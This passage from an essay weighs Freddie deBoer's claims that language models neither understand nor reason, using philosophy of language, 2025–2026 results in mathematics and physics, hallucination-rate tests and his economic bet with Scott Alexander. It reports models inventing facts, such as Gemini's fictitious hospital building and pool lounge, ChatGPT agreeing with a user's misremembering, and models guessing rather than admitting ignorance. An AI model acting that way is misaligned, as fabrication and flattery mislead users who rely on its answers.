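Other philosophers, called externalists, accept this and say that a word's history determines what it refers to. If Lucy reads on a website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it, she has said something false about Peano even though she knows nothing else about him. On this view, a model can refer to Peano too, because it learned the name from people who were using it to talk about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. The dispute is then about whether a model can have even this minimal intention,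 and deBoer's account of token prediction doesn't settle that.

Cappelen and Dever start from what ChatGPT does instead of how it works. They say anyone can see that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when asked for the capital of France. They argue that understanding a question requires knowing what the words mean, and that reliably giving correct answers requires knowledge and therefore beliefs. Answering is also an action, which requires intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, though they leave aside whether it is conscious.

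DeBoer would object to the first step because it assumes what he denies. Cappelen and Dever reply that we credit other people with understanding in the same way, without working out how their brains function. That is true, but developers train chatbots to give answers that people like, and people like to feel understood. The impression that a chatbot understands is therefore weaker evidence than the same impression of a person.

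Hattiangadi and Schoubye would accept most of deBoer's premises. They agree that models work with statistical relations between tokens and that people produce sentences very differently. They would also agree that useful answers don't prove understanding. Their argument doesn't depend on his claim that models can't look ahead, because planning to end on "rabbit" would not give the word a meaning.

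Cappelen and Dever would grant that models predict tokens and learn language differently from people, but would deny that either fact is evidence against understanding. They note that a hundred-dollar bill is more than the dyed linen and cotton it is made of. They would reject deBoer's view that performance is irrelevant, since ordinary conversation is their main evidence.

DeBoer could strengthen his case by adopting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premise about intentions, but he would have to defend it against the externalists. The premise would also give him no reason to expect models to fail at any particular task, because an output can be meaningless in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's sense and still be a correct proof to anyone who reads it.

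## How has his view held up as models improved?

DeBoer expected models to fail at particular tasks, and we can now check several of those expectations. In the body of *The Rage of the AI Guy* (2025), he asserted that language models do not reason and that they invent facts more often as they become more powerful. In a footnote, he also described limits on planning and causality. He offered the footnote only as a plausible future, but he wrote about these limits in the present tense, so it is fair to check them too.

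### The chess match

DeBoer cited ChatGPT's loss at chess to Atari's 1979 game *Video Chess* as evidence that models don't reason. Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, had set up the match and described it on LinkedIn in June 2025. He ran the game in an emulator at the beginner level. ChatGPT confused rooks with bishops and repeatedly lost track of the pieces. Its replies attributed the errors to the Atari's crude icons, but it did no better after Caruso switched to standard chess notation. He spent about 90 minutes correcting its mistakes about the board.

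Caruso's account suggests that ChatGPT played badly because it didn't keep track of where the pieces were, which is a simpler explanation than an inability to reason. Most chess players would also play terribly if they had to keep the whole board in their heads. The match suggests that ChatGPT had no dependable internal board of the kind researchers found in Othello-GPT. That is better evidence for deBoer's older complaint, that models lack a theory of the world, than for the claim about reasoning.

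The chess loss also came from a single informal session with one chatbot. A commenter in The Motte's *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 4, 2025* (2025), a forum thread, asked whether deBoer would change his mind if someone produced a highly rated language model specialised in chess. If he wouldn't, it is hard to see why the loss should count as evidence.

### Proofs and calculations

Another commenter on The Motte pointed to a better test of reasoning, the International Mathematical Olympiad for secondary-school students. AI systems had reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025. The commenter argued that if models were parrots, they could only repeat, paraphrase or blend what they had read, and would fail at anything that required generalising. DeBoer called the parrot description "a theory with consequences", but the consequences he named were problems with accountability and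 with interpreting the models.

The results of 2026 go far beyond the Olympiad. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed. Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, a *Quanta Magazine* newsletter, that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found a case in which the flow breaks down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that this took them 88 hours and that the proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

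A computer has checked the proof, which requires every step to be written in a formal language. A program then confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, and it rejects a proof with a gap, however convincing the argument sounds. This is a problem for deBoer's account, in which models choose tokens that will seem plausible to a user, because a merely plausible proof would have failed. The agents also could not have found a finished solution in their training text, since nobody had published one.

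The agents may have had help with the idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents deserve less credit for the approach, but they still had to turn it into a complete proof, which most people would call reasoning if a mathematician did it.

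An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof is weaker evidence about what models can do alone, because "AI-assisted" doesn't specify how much of the reasoning came from people.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several of the model's answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. This is hard to explain if the model was only producing the answer a human author would most likely have written. However, the problems were well defined, so the test doesn't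 show whether the model could think of a problem worth solving.

"LLMs don't reason" has turned out to be wrong as a prediction about what models can do. DeBoer can still defend it as a claim about what happens inside them, but he would need a better argument than one based on their performance.

The argument that models do not plan has also weakened. Thousands of agents worked on one problem for more than three days, which is hard to do without some kind of plan. Part of the planning may have come from the mathematicians in charge or from software that divided up the work. Hanna and Ameisen found that smaller models seldom look more than a few words ahead in a sentence, but a model with that limit could still plan a long project by writing the plan down and going back to it.

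The evidence on causality is less clear. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as whether a party will win the next election. The best systems are specialised, but he estimates that general models like ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. But a forecaster can do well on such questions by knowing how often similar things have happened, without knowing what causes them.

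Causality matters more for what Alexander calls conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chances of a stock market crash. Knowing how often the two have occurred together wouldn't be enough, because a bad economy might cause both. Alexander lists these forecasts among the remaining challenges, so deBoer may yet be right about this limit.

Douglas Hofstadter, one of deBoer's own authorities, had changed his mind long before these results. In January 2023, deBoer had cited Hofstadter's program for solving jumble puzzles as an example of a more human kind of AI. In June, Hofstadter told the game designer Amy Jo Kim in an interview that systems like ChatGPT had shaken some of his core beliefs. He had always thought that computers could rival human intelligence in principle, but had believed this was too far off to worry about. He now expected them to surpass people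 soon.

Hofstadter's change of mind does not affect the jumble example, which was about how closely a program's methods resemble a person's. It is also only one man's reaction to the models of 2023. But deBoer can no longer cite him to support the view that machines are nowhere near thinking.

### Invented facts

DeBoer has a stronger case when he complains that models make things up. Some evidence from 2025 supported his claim that the problem was getting worse. In OpenAI's own tests that April, its new o3 model gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. DeBoer gave a smaller example from his own use of ChatGPT. He had misremembered the contestants on an old television show, and ChatGPT went along with his mistake.

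DeBoer gave a much better example that winter in *LLM Hallucinations Are Still Absolutely Nuts*. A graduate student researching Connecticut Valley Hospital, where deBoer had been a psychiatric patient about twenty years before, had used Google's Gemini in its "Thinking" mode to fill some gaps. Gemini described a "Vance Building" with high ceilings and large windows, where patients went for classes and work. According to deBoer, no such building exists, though a road called Vance Drive runs through the grounds. Gemini also described "The Club", a basement lounge with pool tables and a jukebox, where patients from different wards met and began romances.

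DeBoer admits that his memories are old, and he could not rule out the underground tunnels that Gemini also mentioned. One of his readers wondered whether the student had asked for something like a story, which might explain the romances but not the invented building. DeBoer's best objection, that nobody would open a pool hall for patients who are not allowed belts or shoelaces, does not depend on his memory.

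A person who knew about locked wards and pool cues would probably have connected the two and seen the problem. That is what deBoer means by using a theory of the world, and Gemini's failure to do it supports him far better than the chess match does. Gemini may have had the relevant facts and failed to use them, but that would also be a serious failure of understanding.

More recent tests show large differences between models. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model could not answer correctly, this is the share on which it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. The rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

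These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model answered 70 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean that it answered about 18 of the other 30 wrongly and declined to answer 12. A rate of 4% would mean about one wrong answer. A low rate doesn't mean that a model answers more questions correctly, since one that declined to answer anything would have a rate of zero.

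The low rates of invented facts in Google's models count against the idea that more powerful models must invent more. Another point deBoer made in 2025 has held up better. He argued that how often models invent facts matters less than that they do it at all. If users can't tell which answers are false, they have to check all of them, and they lose much of the benefit of using a model.

DeBoer believes models guess because developers built them to give plausible answers and make users feel informed. That may well be true, but it is a reason to doubt that the guessing shows an absence of thought. Students also guess in exams when wrong answers lose them no marks, and they guess less when wrong answers are penalized.

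The explanation may also help us see why the same kind of system can do new mathematics and invent a pool hall. Developers can reward a model for a correct proof because a computer can check it, but no computer can check a description of life on a psychiatric ward. Early in 2026, a reader of Scott Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, drew a similar contrast. The reader said that models sometimes performed at an elite level on well-defined, checkable tasks, but thought their visual perception was often worse than a toddler's.

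### The bet with Scott Alexander

In February 2026, deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the US economy in the next three years. A page on the prediction market Manifold, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, lists the 17 conditions that would all have to be true on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%. Economic output, adjusted for inflation, must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level. No occupational category in the government's labour statistics may have lost half its jobs.

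In a passage that Kling quotes, he says he chose economic measures because they are more or less objective, while people can argue endlessly over whether a machine has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Economic measures make the bet easier to judge, but they also shift the argument from what models are to what happens to the economy.

Alexander proposed ten years instead of three, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), which summarizes an interview deBoer gave on 18 February. DeBoer called this a motte-and-bailey, in which AI enthusiasts make an extravagant claim and retreat to a safer one when challenged. The two had not agreed on terms by then, and apparently neither has announced an agreement since.

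The accusation is only partly fair. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, so it was reasonable to offer him a bet about 2029. But the forecast deBoer attacked in his 2025 essay was about whether people would still get type 2 diabetes in 2070, and a ten-year bet is consistent with that. In the interview, deBoer's main example of an extravagant claim was that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. He attributed it to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so it isn't evidence that Alexander was retreating.

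Traders on Manifold have put deBoer's chance of winning the bet at 61%, and Kling puts it at about 60%. Kling still rejects deBoer's scepticism, because he expects many or all of the limits to be broken within six or eight years. *zeshen's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes deBoer's side on every condition except the one about occupations.

DeBoer could lose the bet even if models do not think. Manifold also has a market on each condition, and traders have given the one about occupations a 71% chance of holding, the lowest of those shown. The wording leaves unclear how broad a category has to be, and one trader suggested that interpreters and translators were already very vulnerable. Software could take half of their jobs without understanding language, and deBoer once compared ChatGPT to Google Translate.

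He could also lose because of a disaster unrelated to AI. Replying to readers under Kling's post, he said unemployment had been 15% only five years earlier for other reasons, and that he had found it difficult to set limits that such a catastrophe would not break.

On the other hand, deBoer could win even if models do think. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would not affect any of the 17 measures. Output could also rise by 35% in three years, or about 10.5% a year, without making him lose. One trader on Manifold objected that growth just short of this would be extraordinary and would support Alexander's view, but deBoer would still win the money. Businesses may also be slow to adopt a capable technology, and governments may restrict it.

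According to TBPN Digest, deBoer allowed in the interview that AI would be meaningful and would eliminate some jobs. This was not much of a revision, since he had said in 2023 that it might make many jobs obsolete. He did not retract his statement from earlier that winter that models neither think nor feel. All of this came before the autumn's results in mathematics and physics. In the earlier essay, deBoer had asked for proof of what AI was "actually, genuinely doing, now, today", and those results are a good answer, even if they have not transformed daily life.

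### Believers' motives

DeBoer also spends much of his essays explaining why people believe in AI. In 2025, he wrote that enthusiasts really wanted to escape commuting, student loans, illness and death. In 2026, he traced Ross Douthat's interest in Moltbook to a longing he found throughout Douthat's books.

The post on The Motte that began the 2025 discussion calls this Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why someone is wrong before showing that they are wrong. Suppose you tell me you have €2,000 in the bank. I could speculate that you are embarrassed about your spending, but I would have to check the balance to find out whether you are right. The post's author shares many of deBoer's doubts about AI and credits him with serious factual arguments, but thinks the psychology wastes his readers' time.

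This criticism is right. A hopeful person can still be correct about what a model can do, even though wishful thinking may well explain some people's enthusiasm. Guesses about motives are also easy to get wrong. DeBoer suggested that Yascha Mounk's anger at people who avoid language models came from using them to do most of his writing. Mounk denied it, and deBoer added a note to the essay accepting the denial.

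His critics sometimes do the same to him. Kling, for instance, describes deBoer as one of the people who just hate the technology, which may be true but doesn't show whether he is right about it.

According to TBPN Digest, deBoer pointed out in the interview that Amodei has a financial incentive to exaggerate what AI will do to jobs. That is a good reason to be wary of Amodei's forecast, because we have to rely on his word for it, but a much weaker reason to doubt a mathematical proof that a computer has checked.
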